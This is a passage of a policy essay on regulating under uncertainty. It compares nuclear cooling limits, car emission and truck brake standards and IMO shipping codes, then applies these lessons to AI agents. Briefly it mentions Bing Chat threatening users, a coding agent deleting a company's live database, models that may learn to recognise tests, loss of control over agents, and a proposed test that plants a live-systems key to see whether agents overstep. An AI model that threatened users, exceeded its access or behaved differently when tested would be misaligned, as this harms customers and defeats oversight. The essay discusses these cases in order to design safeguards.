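The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted the regulatory staff's final position but wanted it to be "a living document". In its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), it acknowledged that some evidence already supported looser assumptions, but it wanted a more substantial demonstration before they were relaxed. It agreed that the newest and most powerful reactors might start below full power while operators gained experience. It also pressed for better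 cooling systems, with so much water available that nobody would need elaborate calculations to show they were adequate. Building such a system can sometimes cost a company less than the research needed to resolve the uncertainty.

### What LOFT found

LOFT was a real reactor with a thermal output of 50 megawatts, about a sixtieth of a commercial plant's, and its designers scaled the coolant volumes and flow areas to match. Tests without nuclear heat began in 1976, and the team first tested a large break with a nuclear core in December 1978. By the end of 1982 it had run 43 tests, which also covered small breaks and losses of power.

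In the LOFT simulations, the cladding stayed more than 600°F cooler than the official Appendix K methods predicted, according to a draft staff paper circulated with a memo by Minners (1985), *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide*. The paper also reviewed research on individual assumptions, some of it from other rigs.

| Uncertainty | What the 1974 rule assumed | What later research found |
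|---|---|---|
| Heat from radioactive decay | 20% above the standard estimate | Over 20% too high early in the accident |
| Dried-out cladding becoming wet again | Not during the initial loss of coolant | It did in LOFT, and this cooled the rods |
| Emergency water bypassing the core | All of it lost while steam swept it out | The rig's size and the timing of injection explained the Semiscale result |
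| Swollen cladding blocking the flow | Utilities had to allow for it | Blockages did not worsen cooling as water refilled the core |

The paper reported that one of the required models was nonconservative, meaning it erred on the unsafe side, and that others, such as the model for water leaving the break, were inadequate. The overall margin was very wide but uneven, and the AEC had no way to know that in 1974.

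The LOFT reactor was one-sixtieth the size of a power plant, so it couldn't directly prove how a power plant would behave. Researchers used it mainly to check new computer models, which they also compared with results from other rigs. A model that predicts results at several scales deserves more trust at the next scale up. This was not quite enough for the bypass problem, because the effect depended so heavily on size, and the NRC was counting on a full-size test vessel in Germany for the final proof. Because LOFT used nuclear fuel, it also showed that real fuel rods cooled better than the electric heaters that stood in for them in most other experiments.

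By 1985 American and foreign organisations had spent more than $1.5 billion on this research. To preserve a safety margin while allowing realistic models, the NRC staff considered lowering the limits of 2,200°F and 17%. They preferred to keep the limits and have each utility estimate and account for the uncertainty in its own calculation. Minners, who headed the branch that reviewed the draft, supported the change but called its treatment of uncertainty "a fatal flaw". The draft did not specify how conservative a result had to be, so reviewers would have had to improvise.

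The NRC adopted the realistic option in 1988, though utilities may still use Appendix K instead. A utility using the realistic option must show a high probability that its plant would stay within the limits, and the NRC accepts 95% as high enough in its guidance. Because this option made the margin explicit, the margin could shrink as evidence improved, without another change to the rule.

The change came nearly ten years after the first nuclear test in LOFT. The NRC had announced in December 1978 that it was considering revising the rule, but the accident at Three Mile Island a few months later took up the staff's time. The change would also save money, and one of Minners's colleagues, Bob Colmar, thought that industry should initiate any change made mainly for that purpose. Minners replied that the savings would go to electricity customers, who had no advocate except the government, and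 that the NRC had some responsibility for "knowingly imposing the original overly conservative rule". The draft valued the extra electricity at several hundred million dollars a year, though Minners thought its assumption of a 5% increase in power was unsupported.

### What the margin did not cover

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor slowly lost water. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut the flow back. Much of the core melted. The criteria covered small breaks as well as large ones, but most of the argument and much of the research had been about a break in the largest pipe. Calculations of how well the equipment would cool the fuel were little help if operators reduced the flow.

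Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a sister plant had gone through a very similar event at low power and without serious damage. Bert Dunn, a safety engineer at the company that designed both plants, drafted advice to operators that would probably have saved the reactor, but it never reached the people running Three Mile Island. The NRC had spent heavily on planned experiments, while this cheap evidence from ordinary operation went unused.

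The limits themselves were also a problem. NRC research found that cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal operation and can then become brittle at combinations of temperature and oxidation that the rule allows. A plant could therefore meet the limits of 2,200°F and 17% oxidation with cladding too brittle to survive. NRC staff reviewed the operating plants and judged them safe to keep running, partly because the calculations behind their licences were still pessimistic in other ways.

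The old margin had thus covered a mistake that nobody had in mind when the AEC chose the margin. This complicates the case for trimming margins. LOFT and other experiments had measured decay heat and lost water, which was good reason to remove the allowances for them. But LOFT gave no information about the hydrogen problem, and a utility that used its whole margin to raise power would have lost some protection against it.

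Correcting the limits has taken even longer than relaxing the models. The agency proposed new ones in *Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), and its staff sent a draft final rule to the commissioners in 2016. The commissioners returned it in April 2024. By then Ralph Meyer had petitioned the agency to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the number of fuel rods that burst, because fragments of fuel can escape from burst rods and make the core harder to cool. He proposed caps of 1% of rods for a small break and 10% for a large one, and said reactors in Germany already had to meet them. The agency refused in *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) because it preferred an approach based on the likelihood of different accidents.

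The NRC set out that approach in the July 2026 proposal, which combined 17 measures in one package, as Power Magazine reported. Utilities could choose to follow a new section, 50.46a, instead of the existing rule. The new section would take account of the embrittlement findings and divide pipe breaks by size. To set the dividing line, the NRC started from the break size that experts estimated would occur once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. In a pressurized water reactor, the line would fall at the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop, often 12 to 14 inches across. A utility would still have to show that its plant could cope with a break in the main loop's own pipes, which are about 30 inches across, but under looser criteria.

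This would narrow the margin again, but the new dividing line depends on expert judgment about events that have never happened, rather than on measurements like LOFT's temperature readings. The NRC supported the original estimates, published in 2008, with fracture calculations and later operating records, which suggest that large breaks are even less likely than the experts thought. It also interviewed experts again, but only two from outside the agency. The NRC describes the estimates as representative of US plants, not as an upper bound, so each plant would have to show that they apply to it.

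The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the package in general terms in its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It welcomed justified cuts in excessive conservatism but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could create new vulnerabilities. It had advised separately on the fuel and cooling provisions in 2025. The proposal could still change when the committee wrote in July 2026. Because the new section would be optional, the 1974 limits would stay in the regulations even if the NRC adopted it.

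### Ninety per cent by 1975

The AEC set limits that existing reactors could meet, if necessary by running at lower power. Congress went further with cars. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars from model year 1975 to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models were allowed to, and those from 1976 to emit at least 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models actually did. No manufacturer knew how to do this. Legislators based the 90% figure on estimates of what cities needed for healthy air and left the engineering to the companies. Lawyers call such a rule technology-forcing because it requires more than existing technology can do, in the hope that someone will invent a way.

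Congress did allow a manufacturer to ask the EPA for a single one-year suspension. To grant it, the agency had to find that the technology was not available, that the company had tried in good faith and that the delay was in the public interest. It also had to consider a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which concluded in January 1972 that the technology was not yet available. The EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, nevertheless refused a suspension that May.

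In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent back Ruckelshaus's refusal to suspend the emission limits for a year. The law required cars to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and no test car had covered that distance and still complied. Ruckelshaus had adjusted the companies' results for improvements he expected and predicted that their cars would meet the limits. The court allowed the EPA to rely on prediction but held that it had to show its method was reliable, and that it had not. The judges also compared the two possible mistakes. A needless suspension would mean somewhat dirtier new cars for a year, while a wrongful refusal might leave major manufacturers unable to sell cars, which would do great harm to their workers and the economy.

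Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay in April 1973 and set interim limits. These were strict enough that most new American cars in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust chemically. The EPA and Congress then granted more delays. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, with exceptions for some models. Congress loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides in 1977, and the level it had first demanded for 1976 began to apply only in 1994.

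The schedule failed, but the standard probably did much of what its supporters wanted. Within five years it had helped to bring into mass production the catalytic converter, which manufacturers might otherwise have left in the laboratory. The interim limits kept pressure on them while the final ones were delayed. It helped that anyone with the right equipment could measure a car's emissions per mile by running it through the official driving cycle. But the test worked better for prototypes than for cars on the road, which often polluted more because owners neglected or disabled the controls, or used leaded petrol, which ruined the catalyst.

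### Brakes that passed on the test track

A heavy truck that brakes hard can lock its wheels, skid and jackknife. To address this, the Department of Transportation's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Standard 121 in 1971 and applied it to new trucks from 1975. The standard required trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 miles an hour within a set distance, stay in their lane and avoid locking their wheels except briefly. It was written as a performance standard, but in practice manufacturers could meet it only by fitting stronger brakes and electronic antilock systems, which were new to trucks.

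The truck manufacturer PACCAR and several trade groups challenged the standard. By then the trucks were on the road, and drivers were reporting antilock systems that failed or behaved unpredictably. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the agency had the power and good reason to set such a standard. But it found that the agency lacked convincing evidence that trucks with these systems were reliable and safe in actual use. It suspended the stopping-distance and wheel-lock requirements that had made antilock systems necessary until the agency produced better evidence.

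The decision is somewhat hard to reconcile with the air bag case a year later, in which the D.C. Circuit let the same department rely on experiments as long as it monitored how air bags performed on the road. One plausible explanation is that the truck standard had already led to problems in use, whereas the air bag mandate had not yet taken effect. The kind of failure also matters, because a broken brake control can leave a truck more dangerous than one without it, while a broken exhaust control usually leaves a car dirtier than it should be.

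NHTSA eventually collected the missing evidence by following about 200 truck tractors with newer antilock systems through ordinary commercial service. In 1995 it required antilock brakes again, starting with tractors built from March 1997. The idea had been sound, but the agency had first imposed it on the whole industry before the equipment was ready. A trial of 200 trucks in 1973 would have been a small burden compared with the some twenty years that drivers spent without the protection.

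### When a regulator can go first

The reactor and car standards both used quantities that inspectors could check and that had a known connection to the harm. Regulators of AI agents have few such quantities. They can check whether an agent has a key that lets it delete storage, which is obviously connected to data loss. They can also check how much computation went into training a model, but that is less closely connected to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. The embrittlement findings suggest caution even with a good measure, since the 17% limit was easy to calculate but stayed in force after researchers had found that it did not guarantee what it was meant to.

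To set a margin, a regulator also has to know which direction is safer. For a software agent, fewer permissions and more frequent backups are nearly always safer, so a regulator could be strict about both without knowing exactly how often agents go wrong. Other controls resemble the truck brakes, in that making them stricter may add risk. A device that cuts an agent off as soon as it does something unusual might stop a harmful deletion, or it might interrupt a data transfer halfway and leave the records inconsistent. A regulator should see such a device work in a limited number of real companies before requiring it everywhere.

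It is harder to tell in advance whether a target is unreachable, since a technology-forcing standard is supposed to look that way. Congress could risk being wrong about the 1975 deadline because it had allowed for a suspension and the EPA could impose interim limits. A law requiring AI developers to prove by a fixed date that their models would never deceive a user would probably need similar provisions. Without them, a regulator given only weak evidence would have to ban the products or treat the evidence as proof, and it would be under heavy pressure to accept the evidence.

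The AEC's margin was defensible largely because LOFT was under construction, however slowly. Without a test in progress, a strict standard can last indefinitely, because the people it burdens may not know about the burden and the officials who could relax it gain little by doing so. A regulator that sets a strict limit on AI agents today should therefore be able to name the experiment that would justify loosening it, who will fund it, and when the results are due. The regulator also needs someone to read the incident reports in the meantime, including those from companies where nothing serious happened.

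## Provisional standards and rules that produce evidence

The reactor cooling limits of 1974 had no revision date, and utilities waited until 1988 for a more realistic alternative. A regulator can reduce the risk of such a delay by planning the revision when it issues the standard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for international shipping, has planned revisions to its rules on ballast water and on ships that sail with little or no crew. A regulator that knows too little to write a technical standard can still require developers to produce the evidence needed to write one. Many researchers would start with this kind of requirement for AI.

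### Ballast water: the limit stayed and the test changed

Ships take on water for stability when they carry little cargo and discharge it when they load. The water carries larvae, algae and bacteria between ports, and some species spread uncontrollably where they arrive. In February 2004 IMO's member states adopted a convention that limits what ships may discharge. The water must contain fewer than ten viable organisms of 50 micrometres or more per cubic metre, and fewer than ten between 10 and 50 micrometres per millilitre. The convention also caps cholera bacteria and two other kinds of microbe.

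Nobody had yet shown that a treatment system could meet these limits on working ships. The convention therefore required IMO to review, before the limits first applied, whether suitable technology was available. The convention needed ratification by 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage, so it did not enter into force until September 2017.

In those thirteen years IMO kept the limits unchanged but revised the tests. A manufacturer needs type approval, in which a government tests one example of a treatment system and then approves the whole model. IMO issued guidelines for these tests in 2005, but some shipowners found that approved systems worked badly in cold, fresh or muddy water. In 2016 IMO tightened the guidelines to require testing in fresh, brackish and salt water and assessing how temperature affected the system. It later made the tests mandatory for systems installed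 from October 2020.

A formal trial period, which IMO calls an experience-building phase, began when the convention took effect. IMO planned to gather data, analyse them and then review the convention. Governments and shipowners could report how ships managed their ballast, when equipment broke down, what port inspectors found and what laboratories measured in samples of discharged water. During the phase, inspectors could still stop a discharge that exceeded the limits, but they were not supposed to penalise the ship for that alone if the crew had properly maintained and operated an approved system.

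This was a reasonable bargain, because an owner who expects a fine for a bad sample has a strong reason to avoid giving samples. But it weakened the limits while it lasted, and people can rarely remove a marine species once it has settled. IMO also gave existing ships more time, in some cases until September 2024.

The review has produced a revised annex to the convention, which contains the technical rules. IMO's secretary-general expected governments to adopt it at a meeting that opened on 30 November 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief tells shipping nations to deliver on global emissions deal* (2026). The meeting opened nine years after the trial period began and more than twenty years after IMO set the limits.

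The slow pace had the advantage that manufacturers always knew what they were aiming for. A regulator of software agents could likewise fix the outcome (no agent deletes a customer's live data without a person's confirmation) and plan to revise the test. It could also move much faster than IMO, because replacing a ship's treatment system requires a shipyard, while a developer can update an agent for every customer in a day.

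### Autonomous ships: a voluntary code first

IMO has been more cautious about ships that people control from shore or that steer themselves. In May 2026 it adopted a voluntary safety code for them, after nearly a decade of discussion, legal work and trials at sea. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Under it, the master remains responsible for the ship even when not aboard. IMO plans to start work on a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

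The code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), is still being tried out. It combines prescriptive provisions with goals that designers can meet in their own way. An owner must describe the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, such as the weather and the number of other vessels nearby, and what the ship will do if it leaves them. The code recommends simulating the control system first, but not as a replacement for full-scale testing, so each ship needs its own demonstration.

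When the code took effect, IMO had not decided what data to collect. The working group ran out of time to discuss it in May, so the committee invited proposals for its December session, where the group would meet again to design a reporting template and a data repository. South Korea suggested copying the three stages of the ballast water phase. Japan wanted a standard feedback form, and One Sea, an industry association, asked for strict timelines and a record of what was holding the technology back (IMO lists all three proposals). Few such ships exist yet, so five months without a reporting form probably do little harm. But thousands of companies could start using an AI agent in that time, and each would keep different logs or none.

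The best account of what to collect is Shahbakhsh (2026), *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, written for the industry body Shipping Australia. She proposes that each record state where the ship was, who controlled it, whether it was on a trial or in commercial service, and whether conditions were normal or something had failed. She also asks for reports of near misses and failed handovers of control, with an explanation of what went wrong. She worries most that the evidence will come from narrow, promotional trials in highly controlled settings.

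That worry seems justified, because operators who volunteer for a code are likely to be those who expect to do well under it. Port inspectors could sample the ballast water of ships whose operators would never have volunteered. The country where an autonomous ship is registered could partly correct for this self-selection by making full reports, including bad ones, a condition of the ship's certificate.

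Governments already disagree about the 2032 end date. Several delegations called it unrealistic and suggested 2036, but the working group kept it while conceding that it was ambitious. IMO's road map provides for a series of data summaries, a comprehensive report and then a check on whether the mandatory code is mature enough, after which IMO could change the date. The road map gives no criterion for maturity, so governments that want to wait can always say that the code isn't ready.

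### Rules that ask for evidence

Even a provisional standard requires some idea of what a safe system looks like, and for many AI risks regulators don't have one. Casper and colleagues argue that regulators can still act, and they base this on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those are how a government comes to understand the risks.

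Casper and colleagues argue against a government simply waiting for evidence about AI to accumulate, because the evidence is biased and waiting produces more of it about some risks than others. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A run of successes can hide a danger, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

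Their most persuasive point is that lawyers routinely advise companies not to write down dangers in their products, because an opponent in court could use the documents against them. If companies follow that advice, the evidence a regulator is waiting for may never exist. A legal duty to document risks changes the incentive, because a company that records nothing is then breaking the law.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, which fall into five groups by what they provide.

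| What it provides | Goals |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of which systems exist | Registering frontier models; describing their size, intended uses and behaviour; reporting computing resources |
| Warning of dangers | Developers' own risk assessments; independent assessments |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| Lessons from use | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
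| People able to use the information | Government AI institutes; publication, with a full version for the authorities; comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |

In February 2025 they judged that the European Union fully met nine of these and partly met five. The United States fully met one, by having an AI institute.

Casper and colleagues describe the burden as light, which is true of registration. An independent assessment costs more, and outsiders need access to a company's secrets to do it properly. Still, the largest developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and most of the goals apply only to them. More seriously, a company can satisfy a documentation rule with documents that contain very little information. Casper and colleagues rely on courts and the public to notice, but that will work only if someone with technical skill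 reads the documents and can demand the underlying records.

The PocketOS deletion is known mostly from the founder's account. A duty to report incidents could have given a regulator the agent's logs from Cursor and Railway's record of the deletion call. It could also have provided similar records from companies whose owners never went to the press.

Consultations give regulators some evidence, but not necessarily from the firms that know most. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study counted citations, so it can't show how much unpublished test data companies shared. But it gives little reason to expect that regulators will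 receive such data just by inviting comments.

### Harms that nobody has observed

Incident reports can't help with a harm that hasn't happened yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, groups AI risks by how strong the evidence for them is. Fraud, biased outputs and privacy violations have already caused well-documented harm. The evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems is growing but unclear, and experts' predictions of when these might happen range from months to decades.

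For the unclear cases, the report accepts predictions based on sound theory and comparable historical cases. It notes, for example, that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. This example is somewhat too favorable, because physicists can calculate the energy of an explosion from theories they have tested for decades, whereas no comparable theory predicts what an AI model will do once a million people have it. The report acknowledges that methods for evaluating AI are still immature.

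It also advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. Measuring marginal risk takes an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't, and a regulator may have to require or fund it. The report therefore recommends disclosure rules, legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm after release. It takes no position on any particular bill.

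### The case for waiting

Newsom had asked for the report after vetoing a California AI safety bill. In his veto message he called for policy based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues quote several others who made similar arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against, and that governments therefore shouldn't act on such estimates. Martin Casado, an investor, would rely on existing law until researchers understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems.

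Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made the most careful version of this argument in 2024, writing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. The argument is a good one for bans and detailed design rules. A regulator that guesses wrong can spend years enforcing a requirement that protects nobody, and companies that have paid to comply may defend it against competitors that haven't. The cooling limits, for example, took fourteen years to relax.

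Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had ties to AI or technology companies that the original article did not list. Readers should know about those ties, but the omission doesn't refute the argument. Five of the seventeen, including Bommasani, also went on to lead, write or advise on the California report, which recommends many of the same evidence-producing rules as Casper and colleagues. The two camps therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, and mainly disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release.

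The evidence dilemma makes that question hard, especially if capabilities jump suddenly. In that case, waiting could even make it impossible to reduce the risk, according to a passage of the International AI Safety Report quoted in the California report. Rules that produce evidence ease the dilemma by shortening the wait, but they can't remove it. Some disasters may arrive without smaller ones first, so a government with excellent reports on ordinary failures could still be surprised.

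### Deciding the response in advance

A conditional commitment, often called an if-then commitment, avoids part of this argument. A government or company decides now what it will do if someone demonstrates a stated capability. People who think the capability is decades away can accept the rule because it should impose little burden until then, while those who expect it next year get a response that is ready on time. Both groups have to agree on what would count as a demonstration, which is usually easier before anyone has a product at stake.

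*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes several commitments of this kind in AI companies' own safety policies. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May the company applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google had set below the level it considered critical.

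Legislators could borrow two features from these policies. Anthropic treated an unclear result as if the model had reached the threshold, and Google set its alarm to trigger early enough to leave time to prepare. But the companies wrote these triggers themselves and could rewrite them. In mid-May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that the stronger security standard no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good engineering reasons for the change, but outsiders could not have stopped it because the policy was voluntary.

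A conditional rule binds a developer only if it is specific enough that the developer can't decide whether the condition has been met. Under a hypothetical rule for software agents, an independent laboratory tests each major release before it ships. The laboratory gives the agent 500 routine tasks in a copy of a company's systems and leaves a key to the live systems where the agent can find it. If the agent uses the key in more than five tasks, the developer has fourteen days to ensure that no customer can run the agent on live systems without a confirmation step that the agent can't bypass. The same requirement applies if the laboratory can't complete the test.

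Most of the details prevent a particular evasion. The rule counts uses of a key because the developer could dispute whether a vague trigger such as "dangerous autonomy" had been met. Using an independent laboratory stops the developer from testing a cautious version and selling a bolder one, provided the laboratory can check which version customers get. The clause about incomplete tests ensures that the developer gains nothing by withholding access. Fourteen days is realistic only if the developer has already built the confirmation step, so the regulator should ask to see it working before the first release.

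The rule would also have to specify which official declares that an agent has crossed the threshold, the penalty for ignoring the declaration, and the procedure for appeals. It should state whether the restriction stays in force during an appeal. If the restriction lapses, a developer can keep selling the product unchanged for as long as it can prolong the case.

### Signs that it is not working

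A provisional rule may never end. An extension with no new question to answer and no new data to collect is a warning sign. If the rule lapses when the regulator misses the deadline, its opponents have a reason to stall the review. If it stays in force, the people who benefit from it have a reason to stall. A regulator can limit both problems by committing to publish a decision and its supporting evidence by the deadline, even if the decision is to change nothing.

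Officials may also collect data that nobody uses. IMO plans to gather data on autonomous ships, analyse them and draft the mandatory code at the same time, so the drafters could settle the hard questions before the analysis is finished. A simple check is to ask which decisions changed because of the data. The 2016 revision of the ballast water tests would pass, because shipowners' complaints had led to specific changes. A regulator that cannot name such a change should explain why, and it may have a good reason, such as results that confirmed the rule. If it has no analysts and no budget for them, probably nobody is reading the reports.

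The hardest failure to judge is when someone redefines a trigger just as a product reaches it, because tests are sometimes flawed and a regulator shouldn't have to enforce a threshold it knows is meaningless. The regulator can apply any new definition only to later products, and keep the product that prompted the change under the old definition until an independent reviewer agrees that the test was wrong.

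## How the kind of hazard decides the order

NHTSA could have tried antilock brakes on 200 trucks before requiring them on every truck, and it probably should have, but the AEC could not have burst the cooling pipes of 200 reactors as a test. A regulator can work out in advance how the two hazards differ, and six questions cover most of the differences.

### Six questions to ask of a hazard

The order depends partly on whether a small trial would reveal the harm. Small trials can reveal a drug's common side effects. A company gives a new drug to a few dozen people and raises the dose in steps. If the drug makes one person in ten sick, a trial of 30 people has about a 96% chance of including somebody who falls ill, even if nobody predicted the illness. But the harm has to appear quickly, and in the people the doctors are watching. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women the synthetic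 hormone diethylstilbestrol, and researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters until 1971. A small trial would have had to follow the children for well over a decade, and it would probably still have missed a cancer that rare.

Some harms are too rare to show up in a demonstration. Aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but a test programme usually lasts a few thousand hours. Manufacturers therefore rely on analysis and on tests in which they deliberately break components, and the results depend heavily on their assumptions. On Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, one faulty sensor could make the flight software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Two crashes in five months killed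 346 people. A simulator session in which ordinary crews met the false reading without warning might have revealed the problem, whereas thousands more test hours with working sensors would not have.

A field trial of a gene drive may be hard to contain. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that copies itself, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to fight malaria with a drive that makes female mosquitoes infertile, and in 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that such a drive had wiped out caged populations within eleven generations. In the wild, a drive that works will spread from a few insects. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*, modelled small releases and concluded that existing designs would probably reach most populations connected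 to the one where the drive was released. Regulators usually keep a trial small by capping numbers, but a cap on the number of insects released would not contain such a drive.

Researchers have found two partial ways around this. In Burkina Faso in 2019, the research consortium Target Malaria started by releasing sterile male mosquitoes that carried no drive. This tested the logistics and whether the public would consent, but not the drive. The government suspended the project in 2025. Other scientists are designing drives that stop spreading after some generations. Such a drive would be less effective against malaria, but researchers could try it in one valley without committing a whole continent to it.

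Stratospheric aerosols pose almost the opposite problem, since a small trial is easy but shows very little. Sulphur dioxide sprayed into the stratosphere would form droplets that reflect sunlight and cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues (2010), in *A Test for Geoengineering?*, argued that nobody could test this without full-scale deployment. Engineers could test the spraying equipment, but in a continuing programme new sulphur would enter an existing cloud of droplets and might make them grow. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner, so the programme would need more sulphur. To measure droplet growth, scientists would have to spray into an existing cloud, which would not stay in one place. Because the climate varies so much naturally, they would also have to inject a large amount of sulphur for about a decade to distinguish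 its effects from chance. By then the trial might have disrupted food production for a great many people.

Some climate scientists have replied that a weaker injection, switched on and off over many years, would reveal part of how the climate would respond. They may be right, but such a trial would still cover the whole planet, and it would reveal least about changes in regional rainfall, which worry people most.

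Reversing harm can require repairing the damage as well as withdrawing the product. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are neither flammable nor very toxic, and any small trial would have found them safer than the refrigerants they replaced. Two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone. British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production two years later. That was fast for a treaty, but a UN-backed assessment in 2022 didn't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until around 2066. Stopping an AI product may also be easier than repairing the damage, since a company can switch off a coding agent in a second without restoring the database it deleted.

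The last question is whether anyone will adapt to the safeguards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. A team at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary journeys. Engineers programmed that deception, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Attackers also adapt, by looking for gaps in the safeguards. Adaptation is a problem for both orders because it makes successful demonstrations and written standards out of date. It favours tests whose details the tested party doesn't know and rules that officials can revise quickly.

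### Trial and error, and where it stops working

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked what he called "trial without error", a policy of allowing nothing new until its promoters prove it harmless. He thought nobody could meet that demand, because people discover most dangers by using things. The same product often protects some people and endangers others, so banning it removes the protection along with the danger. Societies that try many things also gain wealth and practical knowledge, which help them cope with unforeseen dangers. Wildavsky called this ability resilience and preferred it to preventing dangers in advance, except where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

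Supporters of precaution reply that some errors are too large to learn from. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection where "serious or irreversible damage" threatens. The philosopher Robert Goodin had made a more exact objection in a 1980 essay against nuclear power, arguing that trial and error suits only errors that are likely to be small and that people can recognise and correct promptly.

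The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed the well-known objection that delay can also kill people, so anyone who forbids every serious risk ends up forbidding both action and inaction. For example, malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, so people could also die if a gene drive against malaria is never released from its cage.

Wildavsky is right about hazards that show up early and often, stay inside the trial and do repairable damage. Demanding proof of safety for such hazards mostly delays the discovery of what is wrong. Precaution is warranted for a gene drive with no built-in limit, and for any aerosol trial large enough to be informative, because the trial would impose the risk it was supposed to measure. Airliners fall in between. Regulators set standards first because they can't wait for rare failures, but much of the improvement since then has come from investigating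 crashes. That worked because no single crash could kill more than a few hundred or a few thousand people.

Wildavsky's argument about adaptation is stronger than his critics usually acknowledge. Nobody can list an intelligent opponent's moves in advance, so defenders have to learn as they go. But they can learn only if each successful attack leaves them able to respond. The weight each of the six answers deserves therefore depends partly on how bad the worst error could be, and a regulator still has to weigh that against the drawbacks of delay.

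### The questions applied to five AI hazards

The table covers models that the developer runs as a hosted service and can change or switch off. A "yes" favours trying the system before setting standards.

| Hazard | Shows in a small trial? | Frequent enough to see? | Can the trial be contained? | Exists below full scale? | Reversible? | Free of adaptation? | Order favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
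| Ordinary malfunction | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, with backups | Yes | Demonstration-first, in stages |
| Cyber misuse | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, attackers adapt | Provisional standard |
| Help with biological weapons | Only through substitutes | No | No | Yes | No | No, attackers adapt | Standard-first |
| Loss of control over agents | Early signs only | Early signs only | Uncertain | Partly | Not if it is severe | No, the system may adapt | Standard-first for containment, then staged trials |
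| Diffuse social effects | Rarely | Yes, but each is slight | Partly | Mostly not | Slowly | No, people and firms adapt | Evidence-producing rules, then provisional standards |

Ordinary malfunction is the easiest case, though three of its cells in the table contain the word "mostly". A regulator can forbid known dangers such as deletion keys now and use staged trials to find faults nobody has thought of. Some malfunctions also appear only when many customers depend on one supplier. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Each crash alone was a nuisance, but together they grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. An update to a widely used AI agent could fail in the same way. A trial at ten companies would probably catch a fault that affects everyone, provided the developer sends each update to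 those ten first.

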